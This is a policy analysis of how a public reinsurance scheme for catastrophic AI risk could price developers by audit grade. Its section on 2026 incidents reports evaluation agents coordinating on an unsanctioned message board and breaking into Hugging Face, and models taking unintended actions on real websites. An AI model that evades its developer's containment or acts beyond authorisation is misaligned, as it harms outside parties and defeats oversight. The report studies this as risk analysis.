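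A public reinsurance layer for AI might go decades without a loss. Its fund would grow, and charging for cover would look pointless, yet developers would be making the choices that lead to the next disaster during those years. If the fund grows too large, a government can pay every developer the same rebate and leave the premium differences between audit grades unchanged. Each developer would then still save the full difference in premium by improving its grade.

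Congress lifted the restriction in 2006 and gave older banks credits of about $4.7 billion for their past contributions. From 2007 the FDIC sorted banks into four risk categories and charged them rates from 5 to 43 cents. It also varied the rate within the safest category, but only from 5 to 7 cents. Between 2007 and 2012 the riskiest quarter of banks in that category failed about nine times as often as the safest quarter. The FDIC widened the range in 2009, and by 2016 it had replaced the categories with formulas that give each bank its own rate.

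Records of bank failures helped the FDIC improve its premium formulas. The FDIC tested its 2016 method for setting small banks' premiums on data from 2006, just before the financial crisis. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the new method scored 0.70 and the old one 0.35. But the FDIC had built the new method from records of banks that failed in that crisis, so it had the benefit of hindsight. An AI reinsurer would have to set its first premiums without such records, which is a reason to start with premiums that rise only modestly as audit findings worsen.

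The FDIC also restricted disclosure of each bank's risk group, because the group partly revealed confidential ratings. An AI reinsurer would need a similar rule. Otherwise, anyone hoping to steal a developer's models could see its premium jump after a security audit and infer that its security was weak.

### Discounts for terrorism security and fees for reactor power

Pool Re once rewarded security with a discount for good risk management. Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018) reports that the discount rose from 2.5 to 5 percent. Businesses could qualify through a programme run by the National Counter Terrorism Security Office or through a new self-assessment tool with police-backed accreditation (Insurance Journal, 2018). The discount rose to 7.5 percent in 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2020), and Pool Re offered 10 percent in a 2022 leaflet. Only policyholders with at least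 £50 million of insured property could use the tool, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*.

These discounts were limited as an incentive because businesses that used the tool assessed themselves and the saving was small. A 10 percent discount on a £50,000 terrorism premium saves £5,000 a year, which would not pay for one security guard. It could still have encouraged a business to make a cheap improvement, such as a better evacuation plan.

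The discounts also relied on each property having its own price. Insurers usually passed Pool Re's tariff on to their customers with a small addition, so a discount could reach the business that had earned it. In April 2025 Pool Re replaced the tariff with a single yearly price for each insurer's whole portfolio, calculated with a risk model. The discounts in its new guide are for policies that cap what the insurer pays, not for better security. Wells (2026) describes another discount, introduced this April, for insurers that put terrorism cover back into small firms' policies as standard. It rewards wider cover, which Britain also needs, rather than better security.

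An AI scheme that priced each insurer's portfolio as a whole would weaken the effect of developers' grades in the same way, because one developer's improvement would lower its insurer's premium only a little.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law behind the nuclear backstop, the government once indemnified large reactors for a fee based on exposure alone. It charged each operator $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal power, so a reactor with three million kilowatts paid $90,000 however well its operator ran it. Private nuclear insurers do adjust their premiums after inspections, but operators' contributions to the industry's shared layer do not depend on care. After a large accident, each operator would owe up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

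### What else a grade can change

A bad grade can raise a developer's retention, lower the limit on its cover, or increase its share of the losses that the industry pays afterwards. The developer pays for these changes only if a disaster happens, so they matter less than their dollar amounts suggest. The table uses the earlier example of a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that costs the public layer $40 billion.

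| Effect of a bad grade | Extra cost to the developer in a disaster | Average extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rises from $0.5 billion to $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 million |
| Developer pays 5 percent of the public layer's losses | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Share of a $20 billion industry levy rises from 33 to 57 percent | $4.8 billion | $48 million |
| Limit on public cover falls from $40 billion to $30 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |

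*Illustrative figures. The 57 percent is the riskiest developer's share of the three developers' expected losses.*

The lower limit is a weaker incentive than it looks, because few developers could find another $10 billion after a disaster. A developer that expected to go bankrupt anyway would ignore most of the threat, and victims would go without the money. The graded levy keeps victims' compensation intact and suits a scheme that collects after the event. However, each developer's grade must be fixed before the disaster, since people would be unlikely to trust a grade that auditors revised afterwards. A premium has the advantage of being due before any disaster, so even an overconfident founder has to notice it.

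A higher retention costs more than the table suggests if the developer insures it privately. Trout estimates that private insurers would charge 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year, so another $500 million of cover would add $30 million to $50 million to the annual premium, if any insurer would sell it. Trout expects the private market to fail much beyond $500 million.

Pool Re already links premiums and retentions. An insurer can accept a retention above its minimum in return for a lower premium, and Pool Re (2024) told members it expected pricing to make the minimum less attractive over time. Each insurer's minimum depends partly on its share of all premiums, so a riskier portfolio tends to bring both a larger retention and a higher price. Pool Re has separate retentions for conventional attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. An AI reinsurer could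 similarly raise a developer's retention only for losses from theft if auditors found a weakness in its protection against theft.

### Can anyone price one developer's risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will ever set premiums that vary usefully with audit findings. They base this on two decades of cyber insurance, which the American government had hoped would lead companies to improve their security.

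Cyber insurers lacked data because companies had no duty to report most attacks and preferred to hide them. The data insurers did have went out of date quickly as attackers changed tactics. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also struggled to judge a customer's security. They might learn from a questionnaire that a company used multi-factor authentication, but not that it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to rivals that asked for less. Insurers also did not know which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers who oversaw investigations sometimes kept that information out of the records so that plaintiffs would not find it.

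Cyber insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so customers learned that better security would not save them money. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where systems are harder to assess and experts agree less about what makes them safe. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests directly.

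A public reinsurer would avoid some of these problems. As the only seller of its layer, it could insist on intrusive audits without losing customers to a laxer rival, and it could make incident reports a condition of cover. It would still not know which safeguards matter most, and its knowledge would go out of date. In terms of the slope rule, Schwarcz and Wolff predict that error will be much larger than the real differences between developers. If they are right, the slope should be near the bottom of the range, where a graded premium achieved nothing in the three-developer example.

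Trout accepts that insurers lose an important tool when they cannot price a company's own technology, but makes two replies. First, insurers can refuse to cover customers who have not adopted a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Second, even a crude price discourages deployment, which Trout thinks competition has made too fast and too widespread.

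Insurers need auditors to verify conditions of coverage as much as to set prices, although checking one control is easier than estimating a whole company's risk. Schwarcz and Wolff noted that cyber insurers struggled to check whether customers put required controls in place and kept them there.

How much a crude price restrains risk-taking depends on what it is charged on. In the earlier calculation, a developer with $20 billion in revenue faced a base charge of $200 million, or 1 cent per dollar of sales. That would discourage only sales that earned the developer less than 1 cent of profit per dollar, and it would apply at the same rate to a spelling checker and to an agent that runs a power grid. If nearly all the risk came from 100,000 agents with access to critical systems, charging the $200 million on those agents alone would come to $2,000 a year for each, and customers with little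 need for that much access would have a good reason to give it up.

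## Checking whether grades track risk when there is no loss history

Charging one developer twice the premium of another assumes that the first is about twice as risky. A government could test this by checking the grades' reliability and validity separately. Reliability is how consistently repeated audits of the same developer would give the same grade. Validity is how closely better grades correspond to a lower risk of the insured loss. Grading developers by the length of their security policies would be almost perfectly reliable, since anyone can count pages, but it would have little validity because a long policy does not in itself prevent theft.

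Insurers usually check whether their grades track risk by comparing them with later losses. A car insurer learns within a few years whether the drivers it charges least also crash least. A public reinsurance layer for AI would cover a handful of developers against losses that might come once in a century, so it would need other evidence.

### How long the losses would take

Imagine that developers with poor grades each have a 0.4 percent chance a year of causing an extreme loss, and developers with good grades a 0.2 percent chance. A statistician who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, needs about this many developer-years in each group:

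n = 7.85 × (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two yearly risks, 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and a developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The test needs about 11,800 developer-years per group. With three developers in each group, it would take about 3,900 years, and about 70 disasters would happen in that time.

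A wider gap in risk shortens the wait for enough data, but not by enough. In the three-developer example, the riskiest developer starts out four times as dangerous as the least risky. Distinguishing a 1 percent yearly risk from a 0.25 percent one would still take about 1,700 developer-years per group, or nearly 600 years with three developers in each group.

A record without extreme losses also proves little. If six developers went ten years without one, those 60 developer-years would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an average risk above about 5 percent a year. At $40 billion per loss, a 5 percent risk means an expected loss of $2 billion a year per developer, five times the figure for the riskiest developer in the example. The record would also be out of date, because most of it would cover models the developers had since replaced.

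Nuclear insurers had the same shortage of large losses. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, describes how they adjusted rates to past experience. They counted ordinary losses over ten years in full, but large losses over twenty years only in part. For large losses, the actuaries gave the actual figure a weight Z, between 0 and 1, and gave the remaining weight to the figure they had originally expected. If they had expected ordinary losses to use up 40 percent of premiums and large losses 20 percent, and the actual figures were 30 percent and zero, a Z of 0.1 would lower the rate by 20 percent. A Z of 1 would cut it by half, treating the absence of large losses as proof that they never happen. An AI reinsurer could use the formula to limit the credit it gives for a quiet decade, but not to check whether its grades were right.

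### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser incident or near miss that shares causes with the feared large loss and happens more often. For AI, an intruder might get past a developer's first line of security but leave without the model files, or a model might escape a test environment and do little harm. The same formula shows how much faster a government would learn from precursors than from large losses.

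| What the government counts | Yearly rate, poor grades and good grades | Developer-years per group | Years with three developers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme losses | 0.004 and 0.002 | 11,800 | 3,900 |
| Precursors 10 times as common | 0.04 and 0.02 | 1,180 | 390 |
| Precursors 100 times as common | 0.4 and 0.2 | 118 | 39 |
| Precursors 1,000 times as common | 4 and 2 | 12 | 4 |

*Illustrative figures.*

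Four years is a reasonable wait, but the last row assumes that developers with twice the risk of disaster also have twice as many precursors. If every developer also had four incidents a year unrelated to extreme losses, the government would be comparing eight incidents a year with six, and the test would take nine years. It would take even longer if incidents came in clusters, for example when one faulty setting caused fifty in a week.

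Reporting is the more serious difficulty. A careless developer might have four precursors a year and notice only two, while a careful one has two and notices both. The government would then see two precursors at each and conclude that the grades did not track risk. It could avoid some of this by having auditors search every developer's logs for precursors, using the same definition. The people who count precursors would also need to be different from those who set grades. Otherwise, a developer might get a poor grade because of a known incident, and that incident would then seem to confirm the grade.

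Proving that precursors and disasters share causes requires some disasters to compare. Without them, engineers can still get some evidence by asking, for each incident, what else would have had to go wrong for it to become an extreme loss. An intruder who was one stolen password away from the model files counts for more than one who defaced a website.

### Auditing the same developer again

The government can test the reliability of audit grades even if no incidents have occurred, by sending two teams to each developer, forbidding them to talk to each other and comparing their grades. Both teams should visit at about the same time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so comparing audits done six months apart would confuse auditors' errors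 with real changes at the developer.

The correlation between the two sets of grades, the usual summary of such a test, would be almost useless here. If two teams each audited eight developers and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. The standard deviation of the audit error can be estimated more precisely. If the estimate were 10 points, the plausible range would be 7 to 19. Four teams per developer would narrow that to 8 to 14 but require 32 audits. The reinsurer also needs this standard deviation to decide how steeply premiums should rise.

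Repeat audits cannot reveal mistakes that all the teams share, but planting a weakness could catch some of them. A developer's security chief could switch off a control in a realistic copy of the company's systems without telling the auditors, and the government could record how many teams noticed and how much they lowered their scores. Because the weakness is known in advance, this tests whether auditors find real weaknesses, not just whether they agree. It does not measure how much each weakness adds to the chance of a disaster.

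### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The American terrorism backstop has lacked loss data since it began, so each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed account of an imagined attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this exercise and propose a version for AI. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia, while malware cripples a large cloud provider. The office supplies exact coordinates and assumes that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then calculate their total losses and how much of them the insurers and the government would each bear.

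The Treasury has required insurers to take part since 2017, except those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear plants produced losses above $240 billion. Lloyd's of London has run similar exercises for decades, but Carpenter and colleagues note that only 57 underwriting firms joined in 2023, while estimates suggest that more than 700 insurers answered the Treasury in 2017.

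The exercise estimates how large a loss would be if the event happened, but not how likely the event is. Much of what an audit grade measures is likelihood. No attack has triggered payments under the programme, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates are.

An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that underwriters then assign each one a probability as well as a cost. Its model sorts catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, so the estimate of total risk no longer depends only on history. The paper also proposes keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other, which seems wise because vivid details make a story feel likely even though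 each one makes it less probable.

Insurers' record suggests that this kind of imagination is worthwhile. Trout, in the appendix to his 2025 article, finds that insurers do fairly well at pricing risks they have thought about and fail badly at pricing those they have not. Life insurers model pandemics and came through COVID-19 without great trouble. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption cover. Before September 2001, American insurers mostly included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion.

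To test grades, a government could give underwriters the audit reports of two developers, with the names and grades removed, and ask how likely the same scenario would be at each. If the underwriters judged the better-graded developer to be riskier, the disagreement would need an explanation. If they agreed with the grades, that would show only that underwriters and auditors interpret the same evidence in the same way. Underwriters could also borrow figures from comparable events, a method that *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends where AI losses are missing. Their estimates would then depend heavily on which events they chose, since the theft of a model could be compared to a data breach or to the theft of a weapon.

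### Paying experts to be honest

People inside AI companies know the most about the risks, but a company whose fee depends on its risk has a reason to understate it. To get around this, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that every developer training a model above a certain level of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, be required to buy a government indemnity and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how severe various disasters would be, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they are. If respondents put the chance of a $40 billion disaster from one training run at 0.5 percent, the fee would be about $200 million.

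The survey would pay people using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. The method rewards honest answers to questions nobody can check, such as whether a developer's yearly risk of causing a disaster exceeds 0.5 percent.

1. Each expert answers yes or no, and also forecasts what share of the other experts will say yes.
2. The government compares the actual share with the typical forecast. Say 40 percent answer yes, and the forecasts averaged 25 percent. "Yes" has turned out to be surprisingly common.
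3. Each expert scores the logarithm of the actual share divided by the forecast share for the answer he or she gave. Everyone who said yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47. Everyone who said no scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22.
4. Each expert also earns a score for the forecast. Someone who predicted 40 percent exactly would score zero, and someone who predicted 10 percent would score about −0.31.
5. The government pays each expert according to the two scores together.

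An honest answer tends to earn more because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that others have seen something similar, and so will expect more yes answers than the average forecaster does. For that expert, "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that if everyone else is honest, each person earns the most on average by being honest too. The result requires many respondents, and few people may know enough about a particular developer.

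Developers still have a financial reason to answer low. If the average answer in a survey of 40 people sets the fee, a developer that believes 0.5 percent but answers zero would cut its own $200 million fee by $5 million, so the payment for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout suggests either making the payments very large or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. With the second method, eight developers could still agree to answer zero for one another, which would cut each fee by about $36 million.

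Trout expects rivalry to break such a pact, because each developer would gain by cheating and raising its competitors' fees. That is plausible, but the same rivalry gives developers a reason to exaggerate their competitors' risks. A developer that claimed a 5 percent risk for a competitor would add $45 million to that competitor's fee. Using the median instead of the average would limit both collusion and exaggeration. A single extreme answer barely moves the median, and eight colluders would shift it only to about the 40th percentile of the independent experts' answers. Trout's own safeguards are heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of respondents with no stake in the fee. He would also forbid participants to poll experts just before the survey, because the method works only if forecasts reflect what people privately know.

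The scoring never compares the experts' answers with actual outcomes. If all the experts honestly underestimate the risk of theft, they will be paid for doing so. The survey can offer an independent ranking of developers by people who have not seen their grades. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, and in his research agenda he still treats forecasting catastrophic risk as the critical challenge in building a good federal backstop.

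### What bond investors would pay

With a catastrophe bond, investors would stake their money on an estimate of the risk. They buy the bond, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. The investors collect a high yearly payment, called a coupon, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose them for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

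They estimate that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average and would want four to six times that as compensation for uncertainty, on top of the expected loss, for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. That is about the size of the private retention in the July industry report, so the bonds would cover losses far below the public layer.

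The price of such a bond doesn't measure risk directly, because it also depends on how much compensation investors want. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 2 percent if investors want five times the expected loss as compensation, but 4 percent if they want twice the expected loss. Reti and Weil say that a lack of buyers would suggest that developers and regulators had underestimated the danger. It could equally mean that investors disliked a bond that would fail on the same day their technology shares crashed.

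Comparing developers avoids some of this. If investors want the same multiple for both, a developer that must pay 14 percent has 1.4 times the expected loss of one that pays 10 percent, whatever the multiple is. But the proposal sets part of each coupon from an index of the developer's safety practices, much like an audit grade. Better-graded developers would pay less by formula, so the coupons would prove nothing about the grades. Resale prices would be more useful evidence. If a poorly graded developer's bonds kept selling for more than a well-graded developer's, investors would be betting that the index had overcharged the first. With only $70 million to $100 million of bonds per developer, there might be too little trading to tell.

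Bonds could also pay out when industry-wide losses passed a set total, one of three possible triggers that Reti and Weil list. This trigger would avoid disputes about which company caused the losses, but they warn that it could weaken each developer's incentive to take care. The bond's price would also give no information about any single developer.

### Where grades have matched outcomes, and where they have not

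Nuclear power is the nearest comparison because it also has few operators and very rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures US reactors, employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant and set an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry's own institute normally keeps private. Three sets of inspectors with different employers therefore largely agreed about which plants were well run. Their agreement is good evidence that the ratings are reliable but weaker evidence that they are valid, since nobody has compared the factor with serious accidents, which have been far too rare for such a comparison.

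There is a better test of the insurers' overall price level. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years, while the best-known government-commissioned study, from 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, those rates mean an accident every four years and every 200 years respectively. A 1992 retrospective study found that the insurers had been more accurate. Trout treats this as a success for private underwriting, and it is impressive. But the 1981 study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have had newer evidence. Premiums also include costs and a margin for uncertainty, which make the implied accident rate look higher. And an accurate average does not show that the insurers charged riskier plants more.

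Cyber insurance shows the same gap between the average and the individual customer. Trout finds that claims took only 32.4 percent of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. He concludes that insurers price cyber risk well in total, but adds that this is little evidence of how well they price individual policyholders. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, came closer to testing that in 2023, when it matched several hundred clients' answers about their security with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they did not need, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which many insurers required, made much less difference and mainly helped companies that used it everywhere. The answers were self-reported, and careful companies probably did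 many other things right. Still, the claims data showed that insurers may have been insisting on the wrong control, and an AI reinsurer would want to know whether its own test has the same problem.

Hospital accreditation has been tested on a far larger scale. Most American hospitals pay a private body to accredit them, and state agencies inspect the rest. A 2018 study in the *BMJ* by Lam and colleagues compared outcomes for more than four million older patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. Among surgical patients, 2.4 percent died in both groups. Readmissions for medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals. The study suggests that private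 accreditation adds little to a state inspection. It does not show that inspection is useless, because the hospitals without accreditation had also passed one.

*Fudging the Nudge* (2012), by the law professor Daniel Ho, studied over 700,000 restaurant health inspections in ten American jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grades barely distinguished between them. In New York, a restaurant's score did little to predict its later inspection results, and Ho could detect no fall in food poisoning after the city introduced letter grades. New York also diverted inspectors from more dangerous kitchens to settle disputes about grades. An AI reinsurer could check for the first two faults within a couple of years, even with no losses, by seeing whether developers' grades differed and whether a separate team could reproduce them.

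### The grades AI developers already have

Several organisations already grade AI developers, and three did so within days of one another in July 2025. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F. The index gives these grades as numbers. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scored how well companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that tracks what companies do about catastrophic risk, gave percentage scores in seven categories. Five companies appeared in all three.

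| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 35% | 27% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 33% | 17% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% | 21% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 22% | 5% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 18% | 3% | 0.65 |

All three rank Anthropic first but differ somewhat on the other developers. The rank correlation between any two of them is 0.7 or 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only five developers, two random rankings would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine, and at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen.

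Premiums depend on the gaps between developers' scores as well as their ranks, and the raters disagree more about the gaps. If a reinsurer used the earlier rule that each 10-point drop in score doubles the risk, Google DeepMind would be about 2.5 times as risky as OpenAI on SaferAI's scores, but OpenAI would be 1.3 times as risky as Google DeepMind on AI Lab Watch's. In either case, the developer charged more would have good grounds for an appeal.

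Some of the agreement also comes from shared sources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its section on existential safety uses AI Lab Watch's list of research. The panel assigns its own grades, but raters who read the same documents will share blind spots. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how far its seven experts disagreed.

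The 2026 index covers nine developers. Anthropic leads with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. Most of the seven companies in both editions kept roughly the same place, though xAI had the largest fall, from fourth to seventh. Much of this stability may be because the panel of graders and the indicators hardly changed.

The index depends mainly on what companies publish, so a secretive developer and a careless one can look alike. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model files, because they rarely disclose it. In the earlier worked example, theft accounted for 60 percent of the average developer's expected loss. Because the index doesn't measure protection against theft, it could be a poor basis for a premium, even if it encourages openness.

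SaferAI measures something narrower than risk, namely what a company's safety framework commits it to do. In a later study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A developer could score well by promising a lot. Promises have some predictive value, but the 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

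AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, has published four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is. A dangerous developer could receive a very thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a level 1 audit takes a few weeks and uses limited private information, level 2 takes months and includes staff interviews, and level 3 takes years. Level 4 would have auditors watching continuously and is meant to detect deliberate deception.

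So these levels cannot go in the same table as the other scores, but a reinsurer could use them alongside a grade. It might raise premiums more for a bad result from a level 2 audit than for one from a level 1 audit, because the level 2 result is less likely to be a mistake. The existing public indexes would probably not reach level 1, since they rely mostly on public documents.

### Did the grades anticipate the incidents of 2026?

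Two of the best-graded developers had incidents soon after the latest index's evidence cutoff of 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including a few government agencies' sites, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

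Neither was an extreme loss, but both look like precursors of one, since in each a model got around limits its developer had set. The overall grades did not predict either incident. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other companies in the December 2025 edition, and Anthropic and OpenAI still led in July. OpenAI had the best marks for risk assessment, the category that rewards extensive testing for dangerous abilities, and the break-in happened during such a test. A developer that runs more of these tests has more chances for one to go wrong, so a reinsurer comparing grades with incidents would have to divide the incidents by the amount of testing and use.

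The index's category grades were more informative than its total. Both companies received a D+ for existential safety, the category that includes monitoring and controlling models in internal use. That was the highest mark any company got, so both would have looked safe in a ranking despite being weak by an absolute standard. The panel also criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after staff had been using a model widely, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Both comments concerned the right part of the company, but they addressed the timing of tests, not whether test environments would hold.

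Two incidents are too few to show whether the grades track risk. Alibaba Cloud, which got a D−, also had an incident in which a model acted without permission, so these incidents happen at both ends of the table. Developers that look harder for incidents and publish more will also seem to have more of them, and the index gives these developers credit for openness, which can make higher grades appear to go with more incidents. The index's section on current harms has the opposite bias. The panel lowered xAI's mark there because of a scandal over sexualised images, so comparing that mark with the scandal would show a match even if the grades did not predict harm.

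A fair test has to set the grades before the incidents happen and have someone other than the auditors count them. Each January, the auditors could forecast how many precursors of each kind every developer would have per million hours of agents' work, and file the forecasts with the government. A separate team would search the logs for precursors in December. If, for four or five years, the auditors' forecasts for eight developers were no more accurate than assuming the same rate for all eight, the reinsurer would have a good reason to stop charging by grade.

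## Refusing cover and what it costs politically

A reinsurer that gave up audit-graded premiums could still refuse to cover developers that fail a basic safety test. The threat works only if developers believe it, and a government may hesitate to refuse a company whose models run in banks, hospitals and the armed forces. According to an April order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024.

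### Why developers may not believe the threat

A government could waive the test for a developer that fails it, or it could refuse cover and then pay for the damage anyway after a disaster. The expectation of such a rescue creates charity hazard. Economists call the government's side of the problem the Samaritan's dilemma. Before a disaster, the government wants developers to think they will get no help. Afterwards, refusing to help can't prevent the accident and only leaves victims without money. Developers can foresee this, so a promise never to help is hard to believe.

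Trout argues that charity hazard in AI depends on two conditions. The disaster must be large enough to force a government to respond, and the industry must matter enough to the economy or national security for the government to prop it up. He thinks the disasters experts warn about are large enough, and that the industry looks increasingly critical. Besides bailouts, emergency services, relief for victims, favourable loans and government contracts all spare a developer some of the cost. But a disaster could also turn the public against AI and bring harsh new rules, and a developer that expects a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

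In the three-developer example, the riskiest developer would bear a quarter of its $400 million in expected yearly losses, or $100 million, if it had no cover, so it spends $40 million to pass the test. If it thought a rescue would cut its share below 10 percent, it would expect going without cover to cost less than $40 million and would choose to fail. It would also fail if its share stayed at a quarter but it expected the government to waive a failure more than 60 percent of the time. The middle developer, which has less to lose, would stop complying once it expected waivers more than 20 percent of the time.

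An explicit scheme can reduce charity hazard, because the government can ask for something in return for help it would probably give anyway. Trout credits the American nuclear and terrorism backstops with persuading companies to carry more private insurance in exchange for a predictable promise of public money. A developer that fails a pass-fail test is excluded from this bargain and goes back to hoping for a free rescue.

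### Who pays when the government refuses

If cover is voluntary, a developer that fails the test can keep operating without it. Suppose it then causes a disaster that would have cost the public layer $40 billion, but can pay only $10 billion. Victims go without the other $30 billion unless the government pays it, in which case taxpayers bear the loss even though the government never collected a premium.

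Victims might not even get the developer's share. Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few legal precedents settle whether the company that built an AI model or the customer who used it must pay for the harm it causes. They could spend years in court against a company that is running out of money.

If the law requires cover, a developer that fails the eligibility test must stop operating, and its customers lose a service they rely on. Thieves could still steal its trained models, and it would no longer have the revenue that paid for guarding them. A compulsory scheme would need to pay for security at a developer that has shut down, or move the model files somewhere safer.

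The threat to refuse cover would probably be least believable for the developers that could do the most damage. A government could refuse a start-up with little opposition, but refusing the largest developers would be harder because they have the most customers and government contracts. The test might then shut out small companies while large ones got waivers, which would also protect the large ones from competition.

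The government could make refusing cover less painful by compensating victims without protecting the developer. It would pay victims of any AI disaster above a set size, then recover as much as it could from a developer that had failed the test. The developer would still stand to lose everything it owned, as it would if nobody had promised to pay, but refusing it cover would no longer punish victims. For the riskiest developer, this would cost taxpayers an expected $300 million a year, with no premium to offset it. A government that would rescue the victims anyway already faces that cost.

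### How often American farmers lost their subsidies

Since 1985, the United States has threatened to withhold federal payments from farmers, whom it wants to support, if they drain wetlands or fail to limit erosion on vulnerable land. One agency inspects the fields and another withholds the money. Farmers can appeal to the second agency's county committees, which can waive the penalty if a farmer acted in good faith.

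*Agricultural Conservation* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the committees waived 4,948 of 8,118 violations (61 percent) between 1993 and 2001 and gave back $40.4 million of the $59.6 million at stake. Farmers lost about $2 million a year, from programmes that paid out more than $20 billion a year. The committees consist mostly of farmers elected by other farmers in the county, so members were often deciding whether to penalise a neighbour. Inspectors told the auditors that they had less reason to report violations if the committees would excuse them.

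The Department of Agriculture reminded its offices of the rules in 2005, with little effect. In 2006 GAO found that committees still felt pressure to excuse their neighbours, and that farmers had recovered 91 percent of the withheld benefits in 2005. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2021), which covers only wetlands, reports that committees granted 243 of 301 requests for good-faith waivers from 2010 to 2018, some to farmers with earlier violations. Inspectors sampled only about 1 percent of tracts a year. At those rates, a farmer who drained a wetland on one tract and asked for a waiver had about a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing benefits through a random check.

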